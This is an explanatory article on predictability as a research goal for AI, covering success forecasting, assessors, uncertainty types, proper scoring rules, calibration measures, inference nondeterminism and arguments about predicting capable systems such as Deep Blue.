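# Predictability as a research goal for AI: anticipating performance, validity and safety instead of full behaviour

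## What does it mean for an AI system to be predictable?

Predictability, as a research goal for artificial intelligence (AI), means that someone can tell beforehand whether a system will do a given job well and safely. Predicting how the system will do it is usually much harder. Zhou, Casares and colleagues (2026) give the fullest statement of the idea in *Predictable artificial intelligence*. They want to make predictability a research field and argue that it should take priority over performance.

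The paper's main example is a set of six imaginary self-driving cars, A to F, each of which succeeds on 62.5% of its journeys. A grid for each car plots the windingness of the road against the thickness of the fog, with cells coloured green for success, yellow for partial success and red for failure. Car A's failures depend on how winding the road is, so a simple curve that turns windingness into a probability of success separates its good journeys from its bad ones quite well. Fog predicts car B's results similarly well, and cars C and D need both features. For E and F, no simple rule about fog and bends works, and there may be no pattern at all. Although all six cars have the same average, a passenger about to cross the mountains in car A can look at the map and decide whether to go, while a passenger in car F has little to go on beyond the 62.5%.

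The picture adapts one from *Not a Number* (Burnell, Burden and colleagues, 2022), which also reports the contrast in real software. Its example comes from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which AI agents look for rewards in a simulated arena. Two agents, Juohmaru and Sparklemotion, had similar success rates on simple retrieval tasks. Juohmaru did well when the reward was large and close, and its limits were easy to describe. Sparklemotion's successes and failures were scattered across all reward sizes and distances.

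### The terms

The car is the *base system*, the AI system whose success or failure someone wants to predict. An *instance* is one use of the system, such as a journey for the car or a question for a chatbot. *Validity* is how good the outcome of that use is, whether good means correct, safe or satisfactory. Nobody can measure all of this at once, so people pick a *validity indicator*, a measurable outcome that stands in for validity, such as safe arrival or the rate at which a chatbot's answers break a content policy.

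Whether an outcome counts as valid can depend on the indicator used to judge it. Zhou and colleagues imagine a passenger who, after a heavy dinner, asks a self-driving car for the shortest way home. The car takes a gentler detour because the winding road made this passenger sick on earlier trips. The journey failed if judged by the literal request, but succeeded if judged by the passenger's comfort. Predicting validity therefore requires considering the user as well as the machine. Zhou and colleagues use the term *AI ecosystem* for the tasks, AI systems and users that together produce an outcome. An ecosystem can be as small as one person with one chatbot or as large as a road full of cars that react to each other.

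A *predictor* is anyone or anything that estimates validity. It may be a person, the base system itself when it reports its confidence, or a separate model, which is called an *assessor* if it was built for the purpose. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes an assessor trained on records of past successes and failures. It uses the features of a single task instance to estimate the probability of success without running the base system. José Hernández-Orallo, who co-wrote *Predictable artificial intelligence*, does not want to leave prediction to users. He explains in an interview (Hernández-Orallo and Steffen, *Let's Talk AI with José Hernández-Orallo*) that a user who knew perfectly when ChatGPT is right would in many cases have to know more than ChatGPT does, and would then have little use for it.

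### Driving the car and predicting the journey

For a self-driving car, the base problem is driving to the destination. Zhou and colleagues call predicting whether the journey will end safely the "alt" (for "alternative") problem. The car has to turn what it senses into a long series of steering and braking actions, while the predictor only has to estimate the chance of safe arrival from a description of the trip, the car and the passenger. The predictor needs no information about steering, and it can use facts that the car can't access. For instance, if more powerful systems fail on similar tasks, that is a reason to expect this one to fail too.

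Even when a system's behaviour is easy to predict, it may be hard to predict when it will be right. Suppose a program meant to route customer complaints to one of five departments sends them all to the fourth. We know where it will send the next complaint, but to know whether that is correct, we have to work out whether the complaint belongs to the fourth department, which is the problem the program was meant to solve.

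Anticipating a failure also differs from explaining it. When a delivery robot fails to bring a parcel, an engineer may reconstruct what went wrong, but Zhou and colleagues hold that it matters more whether anyone could have predicted the failure before the robot set out. A prediction can be checked against whether the parcel arrives. An explanation can sound convincing and be false, and language models can imitate the form of an explanation without giving the real cause. Hernández-Orallo also says in the interview that people easily confuse explanations with justifications after the fact, and that predictions are usually easier to check. Still, explanations can help with prediction. An engineer who learns that fog blinded the robot's camera can check for fog before the next delivery, and Zhou and colleagues list the reuse of such findings among the opportunities for their field.

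### Three aims

Zhou and colleagues contrast predictable validity with two older goals. A system is *provably valid* if someone has shown that it gives a valid result for every input, as with a car shown to complete every trip. It is *probably valid* if it does well on average, like a car that completes 99.9% of its trips. It is *predictably valid* if people can say, precisely and reliably, on which inputs it will succeed. A predictably valid car may fail often, provided its owners know where it fails and keep it within its *operating range*, the conditions in which they can expect success with enough confidence.

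The paper abandons proof as a goal for general-purpose AI, largely because a proof requires a complete specification of what the system should do, and nobody has one. It also objects to averages, because a system that succeeds on 99.9% of trips still fails on one in a thousand, and the average doesn't show which one.

A car that never fails is perfectly predictable, but so is a car that crashes every time, which means predictability alone is not a reason to prefer a system. Zhou and colleagues claim that people should prefer the more predictable system when other things are equal, and they also make the stronger claim that predictability should come before performance. The six cars illustrate only the first claim, because all six have the same average success rate. They don't show whether a predictable car with a success rate of 60% is better than an erratic one with 90%.

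### What fixes a prediction problem

Whether an AI system is predictable depends on what information the predictor has and what it has to predict. Zhou and colleagues name five choices besides those of indicator and predictor.

Whether a system is predictable depends on the predictor's input features. Car A is predictable to someone who knows the road, but not to someone who knows only about the fog. Predictability also depends on whether the predictor sees the system's output. A forecast made before the system runs can save the cost of running it, or stop an agent before it does damage. A content filter reads a finished answer and decides whether to let it through. Judging a finished output is easier, especially for safety, but it comes too late when the output is an action in the world.

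Predictions can also concern either a single instance or an aggregate, such as a model's score on a whole benchmark (a standard set of test questions). Good predictions for individual questions can be combined to predict the overall score, but the overall score alone is not enough to predict the result on each question. A prediction may cover only the system's next answer or several years of technical progress. The system may already exist or be hypothetical, as when a company wants to know how well a language model will perform before paying to train it.

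Two of the ten examples in *Predictable artificial intelligence* show how much these choices matter. In one, a self-driving car is about to take passengers into the mountains in rain and fog. They have asked for an economical route, left the details to the car, and want to know whether they will arrive safely. In the other, a client gives a language model an outline and asks for an original, even surprising, marketing speech.

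| Choice | Car journey | Marketing speech |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Route, weather, traffic, time, trip settings, state of the car | Outline, make-up of the audience, any restrictions |
| Output seen? | No: the passengers ask before they leave | No, if the client has only the outline; yes, if someone reads the draft first |
| One instance or an aggregate | One journey | One speech, judged by its effect on many listeners |
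| Horizon | The end of the trip | Several months of sales |
| Existing or hypothetical system | An existing car | An existing language model |

Whether the car arrives safely is a yes-or-no question that everyone on board can answer the same day. The speech should follow the outline, contain nothing offensive or biased, and persuade people to buy. A reader can check the draft for offensive passages in minutes, but persuasion can only be measured through purchases over the following months, which also depend on prices, competitors and many other factors outside the outline. The same speech can therefore be highly predictable on one indicator and hardly predictable on another. The car journey can also be treated as a sequence of events instead of a single one. If the passengers want a new estimate after every hour of driving, the predictor can use what has happened so far.

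### Chance and ignorance

Even the best predictor may make some errors. For example, no forecast made before departure could have anticipated that another driver would swerve without warning. Researchers call this *irreducible* (or aleatoric) uncertainty, which comes from randomness that no information can remove. *Reducible* (or epistemic) uncertainty comes from ignorance, which more data or a better model could remove. The uncertainty about Cars E and F could be of either kind, since their failures may be pure chance or may follow a rule too complicated for a simple curve to capture.

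*JUCAL* (2026), a paper on making classifiers' probabilities trustworthy, offers a rule of thumb that collecting more samples reduces epistemic uncertainty, while measuring more features of each sample reduces aleatoric uncertainty. For car E, the owners could log more journeys, so that a more flexible predictor can learn a complicated pattern of fog and bends. Or they could start to record something new, such as the height of the sun. A new feature can explain results that look random. An observer who recorded only the size and distance of the reward would have put the agent Sparklemotion's uneven results down to chance, but Burnell and colleagues noticed that it did fairly well when the reward was to its left and poorly when it was to its right.

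Whether uncertainty counts as chance or ignorance therefore depends on how the problem is described. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that changing the setting can turn one kind into the other, but that a predictor with more features needs more data to learn from. Researchers also disagree about how to classify the error that comes from too simple a predictor. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) reports that some call this error irreducible within the chosen class of models, while others call error irreducible only if no possible model could remove it. Zhou and colleagues treat limited modelling capacity as a reducible kind of uncertainty, so on their view a simple curve's failure to fit car E does not show that E is random.

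The word "reducible" can also mislead. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) proves that some ignorance survives any amount of further data of the same sort. As a rough analogy, suppose that every recorded journey by a car took place in clear weather, and that whether the car copes with fog depends on a hidden fact about its sensors that makes no difference on a clear day. A million more clear journeys would then provide no information about fog, while a single foggy one would settle the matter (or a handful, if results in fog are partly random). The example is artificial, but it illustrates a practical problem. An assessor trained on records of ordinary use can still be unable to predict what will happen in exactly the unusual conditions for which people want a warning.

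### Two words with other meanings

In measurement theory, a test is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Burnell and colleagues use "validity" this way in *Not a Number*. They imagine an agent that finds its way to a reward in half of 100 trials. If the testers add 1,000 trials with the reward directly in front of the agent, and it gets all of them, the test is defective because the score rises to about 95% without any improvement in the agent's ability to navigate. In *Predictable artificial intelligence*, Zhou and colleagues apply "validity" to an outcome, such as a particular journey or answer. The two senses are easy to confuse because all six people who wrote *Not a Number* also co-wrote *Predictable artificial intelligence*.

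*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses "predictability" more narrowly, to mean a system's ability to recognise when it is likely to fail. It treats this as one of four parts of an AI agent's reliability, alongside consistency, robustness and safety, and measures it by comparing the agent's stated confidence with its results. For Zhou and colleagues, such self-knowledge is only one possible source of predictions. For example, a self-driving car that cannot recognise its own limits could still be highly predictable from a weather report. Neither group uses "predictability" to mean that a system does the same thing every time, though many people use the word that way. Rabanser and colleagues classify that as consistency.

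### Where the idea came from

By 2022, Burnell and colleagues had given their example of the cars, and *Training on the Test Set* (Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed, 2022) had introduced the assessor and proposed that every deployed AI system should come with one. In March 2023, research centres in Cambridge and Valencia held a meeting on predictable AI. According to the programme, on the *Predictable AI* page of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, the morning was about predictable systems and the afternoon about predictable futures. The field still covers both. The preprint *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* followed in October 2023, with thanks to the meeting's speakers and participants for helping to shape its ideas. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* had received the manuscript at the start of that month and published the revised paper in January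 2026.

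## How is predictability measured?

Zhou and colleagues measure an AI system's *expected validity*, which is how well it does on average, and its *unpredictability*, which is the best available predictor's error in forecasting how well the system will do.

### The two formulas

Zhou and colleagues define expected validity as

$$\mathbb{V}(p,\mathcal{E}) = \mathbb{E}_{\langle i,s,u\rangle \sim \mathcal{E}}\left[\int v \; p(v \mid \langle i,s,u\rangle)\, dv\right]$$

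The letters $i$, $s$ and $u$ stand for an instance, a system and a user, and the angle brackets combine them into one use, such as one journey in one car by one passenger. The ecosystem $\mathcal{E}$ is a distribution that describes how often each combination occurs. The term $p(v \mid \langle i,s,u\rangle)$ is the probability that this use has validity $v$. The integral multiplies every possible value by its probability and adds up the results, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all the uses. The whole formula therefore gives the average validity of uses drawn from the ecosystem. If a journey counts as 1 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails, expected validity is the success rate, which is 62.5% for all six imaginary cars.

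Unpredictability, $\mathbb{Q}$, takes two steps. The first finds the average score $L$ of a single predictor, and the second takes the lowest average that any allowed predictor reaches:

$$L(\hat p) = \mathbb{E}_{\langle i,s,u\rangle \sim \mathcal{E},\; v \sim p}\left[\, S\big(\hat p(V \mid \langle i,s,u\rangle),\, v\big)\right], \qquad \mathbb{Q} = \min_{\hat p \,\in\, \mathcal{F}_b} L(\hat p)$$

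Here $\hat p$ ("p-hat") is a predictor, which turns a description of the use into a forecast of its validity $V$. The scoring rule $S$ compares the forecast with the actual result $v$, and a lower score is better. $\mathcal{F}_b$ is the family of predictors under consideration, and $b$ is a budget that limits, for example, their data, computing time or number of features. The "min" picks the member of the family with the lowest average score. In words, unpredictability is the average error of the best predictor within the budget. (An extended version also lets the predictor use the ecosystem's history, such as the results of a car's last five trips.)

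Unpredictability therefore depends on the ecosystem, the validity indicator and the family of predictors, as well as on the system itself. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a user called Alice who sends requests to OpenAI's model GPT-5, where neither Alice nor the model remembers earlier requests. The difficulty of predicting whether GPT-5 will answer well has one value for Alice's requests and another for the requests of all users together. If Alice only asks for sums that the model always gets right, her value is close to zero, even if the model is erratic for everyone else.

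The family matters because one predictor may find a pattern that another misses. Car C's unpredictability, for instance, is high for simple curves that use only bends or only fog, and lower for curves that use both. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) had already built such a restriction into information theory, measuring the information in a clue by how much it improves the forecasts of the best model in a given family. The classical definition of information sets no limit on computation, so by that definition an encrypted weather report still contains everything about tomorrow's fog, even though a passenger without the key can't use it.

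In practice, researchers cannot search a whole family of predictors for the best one, so they train one and use its average error on new instances to estimate unpredictability. A low error is good evidence that the system is predictable. The estimate may be too high, however, because a better predictor may exist, so a high error may only mean that nobody has found the pattern yet.

### Scoring a forecast

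The formula requires $S$ to be a *strictly proper scoring rule*, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the true probability, and only by stating it. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the problem to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between the forecast probability $f$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

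$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t (f_t - o_t)^2$$

A forecast of 100% scores 0 if the system succeeds and 1 if it fails. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

Even a perfect forecaster usually gets a score above zero. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Someone who knows this forecasts 70% before every toss. The squared error is 0.3² = 0.09 for heads and 0.7² = 0.49 for tails, so the average is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Nobody can do better without information about the individual toss. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 on average, and a forecast of 100% scores 0.30. In general, if the true probability is $q$ and the forecast is $f$, the expected score is $q(1-q) + (f-q)^2$. Forecasting the true probability makes the second term zero and leaves the first, which is the irreducible uncertainty of the toss.

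Some natural-looking measures are not proper. If we score the coin by the absolute gap instead of the squared gap, the accurate forecast of 70% scores 0.42 on average, while a forecast of 100% scores a better 0.30, so forecasters would have a reason to exaggerate.

The *logarithmic score* is also strictly proper. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. For the coin, the best possible value is about 0.61. (The general formula in *Predictable artificial intelligence* has a sign error, but the figure for the coin is correct.) Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Suppose a car arrives safely on 95% of its trips. A confident forecaster always gives it a 99.99% chance of doing so, and a cautious one always gives it 80%. The confident forecaster has the better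 Brier score, 0.050 against 0.070, but the worse logarithmic score, 0.46 against 0.29. The logarithmic score has no upper limit, so it is very high after a failure that the forecaster considered almost impossible.

Choosing a scoring rule also means judging which mistakes matter. Waghmare and Ziegel describe rules that give extra weight to costly outcomes, which would suit a passenger who would rather cancel ten safe trips than take one dangerous one. They also warn that proper scoring rules cannot assess the tails of a distribution. For example, a forecast of the damage from accidents can have nearly the best possible expected score and still be badly wrong about the most extreme cases.

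### Two cars with the same average

A simplified version of cars A and F shows how the formula distinguishes systems with equal success rates. Half of all journeys are on straight roads and half on winding ones. Car A succeeds on all journeys on straight roads and 25% of those on winding roads. Car F succeeds on 62.5% of journeys on each kind of road, and its failures are random.

A forecaster who knows only the average gives every journey a 62.5% chance of success, which yields a Brier score of 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.234 for both cars. A forecaster who knows the road can do better with car A by forecasting 100% on a straight road, which scores 0, and 25% on a winding road, which scores 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.188. The average score is 0.094, a reduction of 60%. For car F, the best forecast is 62.5% on either road, so knowing the road does not improve the score.

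Car A's figures also change with its surroundings, even though the car itself stays the same. In a region where every road is winding, the best forecast is 25% for every trip, and information about the road no longer helps. In a region where 90% of roads are straight, the best score falls to 0.019, compared with 0.069 for someone who knows only the average.

### What makes up a Brier score

Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into three parts. To calculate them, we put all instances with the same forecast into one group. Group $k$ contains a share $w_k$ of the instances, with forecast $\hat p_k$ and actual success rate $p_k$, and the overall success rate, or *base rate*, is $\bar p$. In the form given by *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019), with the terms in a different order, the split is

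$$B = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k(\hat p_k - p_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} \; - \; \underbrace{\sum_k w_k(p_k - \bar p)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \; + \; \underbrace{\bar p(1-\bar p)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Calibration error is the gap between forecasts and actual success rates. Resolution is how far the groups' success rates differ from the overall success rate, or base rate, so it is high when the forecasts separate successful journeys from unsuccessful ones. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate.

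*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) breaks down the average squared error of forecasts in two steps. First, the average squared error in a group equals the spread of outcomes within the group plus the squared gap between the forecast and the group's success rate, which measures calibration. Second, the spread within groups equals the total spread of outcomes minus the spread between groups, called the resolution.

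The uncertainty term is also the score a forecaster would get by always predicting the base rate. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) uses this score as the benchmark, so a forecast is useful only if its resolution exceeds its calibration error. The table shows the decomposition for the two cars. Its last column is AUROC, a measure of discrimination where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

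| Car and forecast | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 62.5% | 0 | 0 | 0.234 | 0.234 | 0.5 |
| A: 100% if straight, 25% if winding | 0 | 0.141 | 0.234 | 0.094 | 0.9 |
| A: 90% if straight, 50% if winding | 0.036 | 0.141 | 0.234 | 0.130 | 0.9 |
| F: always 62.5% | 0 | 0 | 0.234 | 0.234 | 0.5 |
| F: 100% if straight, 25% if winding | 0.141 | 0 | 0.234 | 0.375 | 0.5 |

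The last row shows what happens when someone mistakes car F for car A. The forecasts are specific and confident, but worse than the plain average.

### Calibration without discrimination, and the reverse

*Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) defines AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A tie normally counts as half. With the best forecast for car A, 80% of successes happen on straight roads and all failures happen on winding ones. A random success therefore has a higher forecast than a random failure 80% of the time and ties with it 20% of the time, which gives an AUROC of 0.9. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so the forecaster who gives 90% and 50% gets the same score as the one who gives 100% and 25%, although only the second pair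 is right.

Most work on language models measures calibration with *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers sort the forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%, and find the gap between the average forecast and the actual success rate in each bin. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of instances in each bin. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that the result depends on the number of bins. In an extreme case, car A succeeds on 100% of straight roads and 25% of winding roads, with equal numbers of each, and a forecaster predicts the reverse. With one bin, the average forecast and the success rate are both 62.5%, so ECE is 0, but with a separate bin for each type of road it is 0.75.

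Forecasts that contain no useful information can also have a low ECE. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) describes a hypothetical language model that answers half of its questions correctly. One estimator gives 100% to every correct answer and 0% to every wrong one, while a second, constant estimator gives 50% to every answer. Both have an ECE of 0. A third gives 75% to correct answers and 25% to wrong ones. It separates them perfectly, but its ECE is 0.25, so ECE alone would rank it below the constant estimator. The Brier score ranks the three sensibly, with 0 for the perfect estimator, 0.0625 for the third and 0.25 for the constant one.

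Rabanser and colleagues illustrate the practical consequences with two AI agents that look for bugs in software. The first reports 90% confidence in warnings that are right only 55% of the time. If a team automatically blocks every code change that this agent flags with more than 85% confidence, it will block many sound changes. But if the warnings with higher confidence are more often right, the team can still act on the most confident half and have people check the rest. The second agent is well calibrated on average but reports about 70% confidence in nearly every warning, so the team cannot tell which warnings to check.

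The two properties also vary separately in real measurements. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three signals of a model's confidence: verbal statements, internal activity and a behavioural measure of consensus. Their ECEs, between 0.036 and 0.043, are statistically indistinguishable, yet the behavioural signal has more than twice the resolution of the verbal one. The ECE comparison is imperfect because the pooled figures come from different sets of questions. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found clearly better calibration in recent ones. Discrimination improved on simulated customer-service tasks, but not noticeably on GAIA, a benchmark of open-ended assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse.

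### The complaint router, corrected

In an example about a program that routes customer complaints, Zhou and colleagues measure predictability by accuracy instead of a scoring rule. They define it as the probability that the best predictor in the family correctly anticipates whether the program will route a complaint correctly. Of the complaints, 35% belong to department 1, 25% to department 2, 20% to department 3, 15% to department 4 and 5% to department 5. Zhou and colleagues allow all computable predictors, assume an irreducible uncertainty of 0.30, and conclude that predictability cannot exceed 0.70. Comparing their four values with the simplest possible forecast shows that two of them contradict the definition.

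| Router | Expected validity | Predictability as printed | Accuracy of always forecasting the more common result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always department 4 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Random department | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Always the right department | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always a wrong department | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A router that always picks department 4 is wrong on 85% of complaints, so forecasting "wrong" every time is right 85% of the time without reading the complaints. The best predictor must do at least as well. The random router is wrong 80% of the time, so its predictability is 0.80. No predictor can do better before the router runs, because the router has a one in five chance of being right on every complaint. The printed value of 0.20 is impossible for any yes-or-no question, because reversing the answers of a predictor that is right 20% of the time would make it right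 80% of the time.

The ceiling of 0.70 may come from confusing the question of which department is right with the question of whether department 4 is right. Even if the best reader can name the right department for only 70% of complaints, a reader can be right about department 4 more often than that, because someone who confuses department 1 with department 2 can still know that department 4 is wrong. Two of the printed values are also above the supposed ceiling.

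After the correction, the random router is still less predictable than the other one. But the gap between 0.80 and 0.85 is weak support for this, because it exists only because the other router fails more often. Forecasting "always wrong" makes the worst router look the most predictable. A router that always picks department 1 routes 35% of complaints correctly, so this forecast is 65% accurate for it, compared with 95% for a router that always picks department 5.

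Comparing forecasts with the base rate gives a better reason. A constant forecast of 20% for the random router has a Brier score of 0.16, and reading the complaint cannot lower it. A constant forecast of 15% for the router that always picks department 4 scores 0.128, but reading the complaint can lower that score. Suppose a predictor can pick out a fifth of the complaints, 60% of which belong to department 4, while fewer than 4% of the others do. Its score is about 0.077, which is 40% lower. This difference between the routers holds only for forecasts made before the router chooses. Someone who sees the random router's choice can compare it with the complaint, and may then predict the router's mistakes quite well.

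Accuracy figures for predictors mean little without the base rate. If an AI system fails, or succeeds, 95% of the time, always predicting the more common outcome is 95% accurate, so a predictor with that accuracy may have learned nothing.

### The system that always fails

A proper scoring rule still gives the best possible unpredictability score, 0, to a system that always fails. Comparing with the base rate doesn't help, because the constant forecast also scores 0 and leaves no unpredictability to reduce. A car that succeeds on one known road in a hundred and fails on all the others would show a 100% reduction in unpredictability.

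The same difficulty affects the predictability score that Rabanser and colleagues use, which is 1 minus the Brier score of an agent's stated confidence. The score depends on accuracy, although they want their reliability measures to be independent of it. An agent that succeeds on half of its tasks and always states 50% confidence scores 0.75. An agent that succeeds on 10% of its tasks and always states 10% scores 0.91, although neither agent's stated confidence distinguishes its successes from its failures.

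Zhou and colleagues respond by considering unpredictability and expected validity together. They look for a *Pareto frontier*, the set of systems for which improving one of the two would make the other worse. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) instead scores a language model and its assessor as a pair, by the share of instances they must reject to keep errors within a chosen limit. For example, a passenger who tolerates no failures would have to reject half of all journeys in car A and every journey in car F or in a car that always crashes.

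## Why not predict everything the system will do?

Nobody can predict every movement of a self-driving car, and Zhou and colleagues argue that nobody needs to, because passengers only want to know whether they will arrive safely. This argument works only if at least some of the obstacles to predicting behaviour do not apply to predicting outcomes.

### Random choices and rounding errors

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At temperature zero the software takes the most probable token, so the same question should always get the same answer.

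A large language model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports an experiment in which a model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City", and the answers diverged further after that.

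The differences come from rounding, which can make the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost when it rounds the first result. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which its chips add numbers, so a user's answer may depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

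*The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes separate remedies for randomness in the choice of tokens and for rounding differences. Engineers can make the random choices repeatable by fixing the starting value of the random-number generator. To address rounding differences, they can use software whose results do not depend on batch size. Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers with such software, but it was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. More precise numbers also help. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small model's preferred tokens when it ran alone and in a batch of 32. Over 32,640 steps, the preferred token changed 320 times with one common 16-bit number format, 45 times with another, and never with 32-bit numbers.

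These changes happen when two tokens are almost tied. A change can be harmless, as when "Queens, New York" replaces "New York City" and both are correct, but an early one can send a long chain of reasoning in a different direction. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With 16-bit numbers, one reasoning model's accuracy on 30 competition problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, or nearly three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only about 1 point. Rounding can therefore change whether a particular answer is right, while average accuracy over many questions stays fairly stable.

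Engineers can remove most of this randomness if they accept the drawbacks. The model's answers would then be repeatable, but people would still not know in advance how it would answer a new question.

### Surroundings, and computations without shortcuts

Even if a car's software always reacted the same way to the same scene, the car's movements would be hard to predict, because whether it brakes at the next crossing depends on whether a child steps off the kerb. Zhou and colleagues' qualitative assessment is that, even leaving chance aside, the environment's behaviour is very hard to predict and the AI system's behaviour is hard to predict, while validity is potentially predictable.

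Some computations also seem to have no shortcut, so the only way to learn the result is to carry out every step. The physicist Stephen Wolfram called this computational irreducibility, and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, cites it as one of the known limits on predicting what programs do. Wolfram's favourite examples are cellular automata, rows of cells that change colour at each step according to a fixed rule based on their own colour and their neighbours' colours. A rule that fits on one line can produce patterns that nobody knows how to work out in advance.

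A system can be irreducible in detail but predictable on a larger scale. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, replaced some irreducible automata with coarser ones that reproduce only the large-scale behaviour. According to *Prediction* (2010), this made even "rule 110", a well-known irreducible automaton, relatively simple and predictable. *Prediction* also gives the example of the roughly 10²⁵ air molecules in an office. Each molecule's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but anyone with a thermometer can make a good guess at what the temperature will be in a minute.

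The analogy with AI is imperfect because physicists can look for whichever large-scale description is predictable, while a passenger cares about arriving safely whether or not that can be predicted. Zhou and colleagues point out that people can choose validity indicators that are easier to predict, but this only helps if the indicator still measures what people care about. For example, an accurate forecast that the car will stay below the speed limit may be of little use in predicting whether it will crash.

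### Predicting the winner but not the moves

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge once wanted to write a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence, but his editor told him that no one could write it. Vinge came to think that writers in general cannot work out what a character much smarter than themselves would do. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, a website to which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky contributed extensively, develops this problem into an argument about chess.

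IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a 1997 match. If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play as well as it did by making those moves yourself. Most people cannot play that well, so they cannot predict its moves. Deep Blue's own programmers could not predict them either, because the program played better than they did. But they knew that it would choose moves in order to win, and that it would beat almost anyone. As a chess program gets stronger, an ordinary player becomes less able to predict its next move and more confident about who will win.

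You can be surer that Deep Blue will beat you at chess than of the moves it will make. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. On each turn, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. Your forecasts of the next move are then the same for both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a much better chance against RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed, and your position is worse than you believed, whereas such a move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Your forecast of the result therefore comes from knowing that Deep Blue selects its moves for their results, not from your forecasts of the moves themselves.

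Even with a much simpler device, such as a thermostat set to 20°C, we can predict tomorrow's room temperature quite well without knowing when the heating will switch on. That depends on the weather and on who opens a window, and the thermostat adjusts the heating to keep the temperature steady. Similarly, a car that brakes for every unexpected obstacle is harder to predict second by second than one that drives straight on, but its passengers can be more confident of arriving.

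Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* restricts the argument to domains too complicated for perfect play and to people who predict without the help of a machine. In noughts and crosses, for example, anyone can learn to play perfectly, so even a superintelligent opponent could not outplay them. A reader's comment below the article adds that we could technically predict Deep Blue's moves by doing all its calculations with pen and paper. This is true in principle, but it would take far too long to be useful during a game.

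To predict the result, we need to know what a player is trying to achieve and how strong the opponent is, as well as how strong the player is. Deep Blue was almost certain to beat an amateur, but nobody could be sure beforehand how its matches against Kasparov would end. It lost the one in 1996 and won the next. The goal in chess is clear, but if we don't know what an AI system is aiming at, or whether its aims match those of its users, knowing that it is highly capable is much less useful for predicting whether the outcome will be good.

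### What Yampolskiy's proof establishes

Yampolskiy presents the argument as an impossibility proof. He claims that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of an AI system that is smarter than any human, even if they know its final goals. Suppose somebody could. That person could then make the same decisions as the system, and would be just as smart. But the system is smarter than every person by definition, so the supposition must be false.

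At most, the proof shows that nobody can predict all of the system's decisions. Each of us would then get at least one wrong, but that could be one in a million. We could presumably still predict that a superintelligent taxi driver would stop at most red lights. The proof also assumes that anyone who can predict the decisions must be as smart as the system. But someone with a copy of the system could find out what it will decide by running the copy, without becoming any smarter.

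The gap between a system's intelligence and ours cannot fully explain its capacity to surprise us, though Yampolskiy suggests, as a simple rule of thumb, that the two are proportional. Dice are unpredictable and have no intelligence. Yampolskiy himself quotes Arbital's point that an AI system less competent than a human can also be unpredictable if it searches among options that people find hard to handle.

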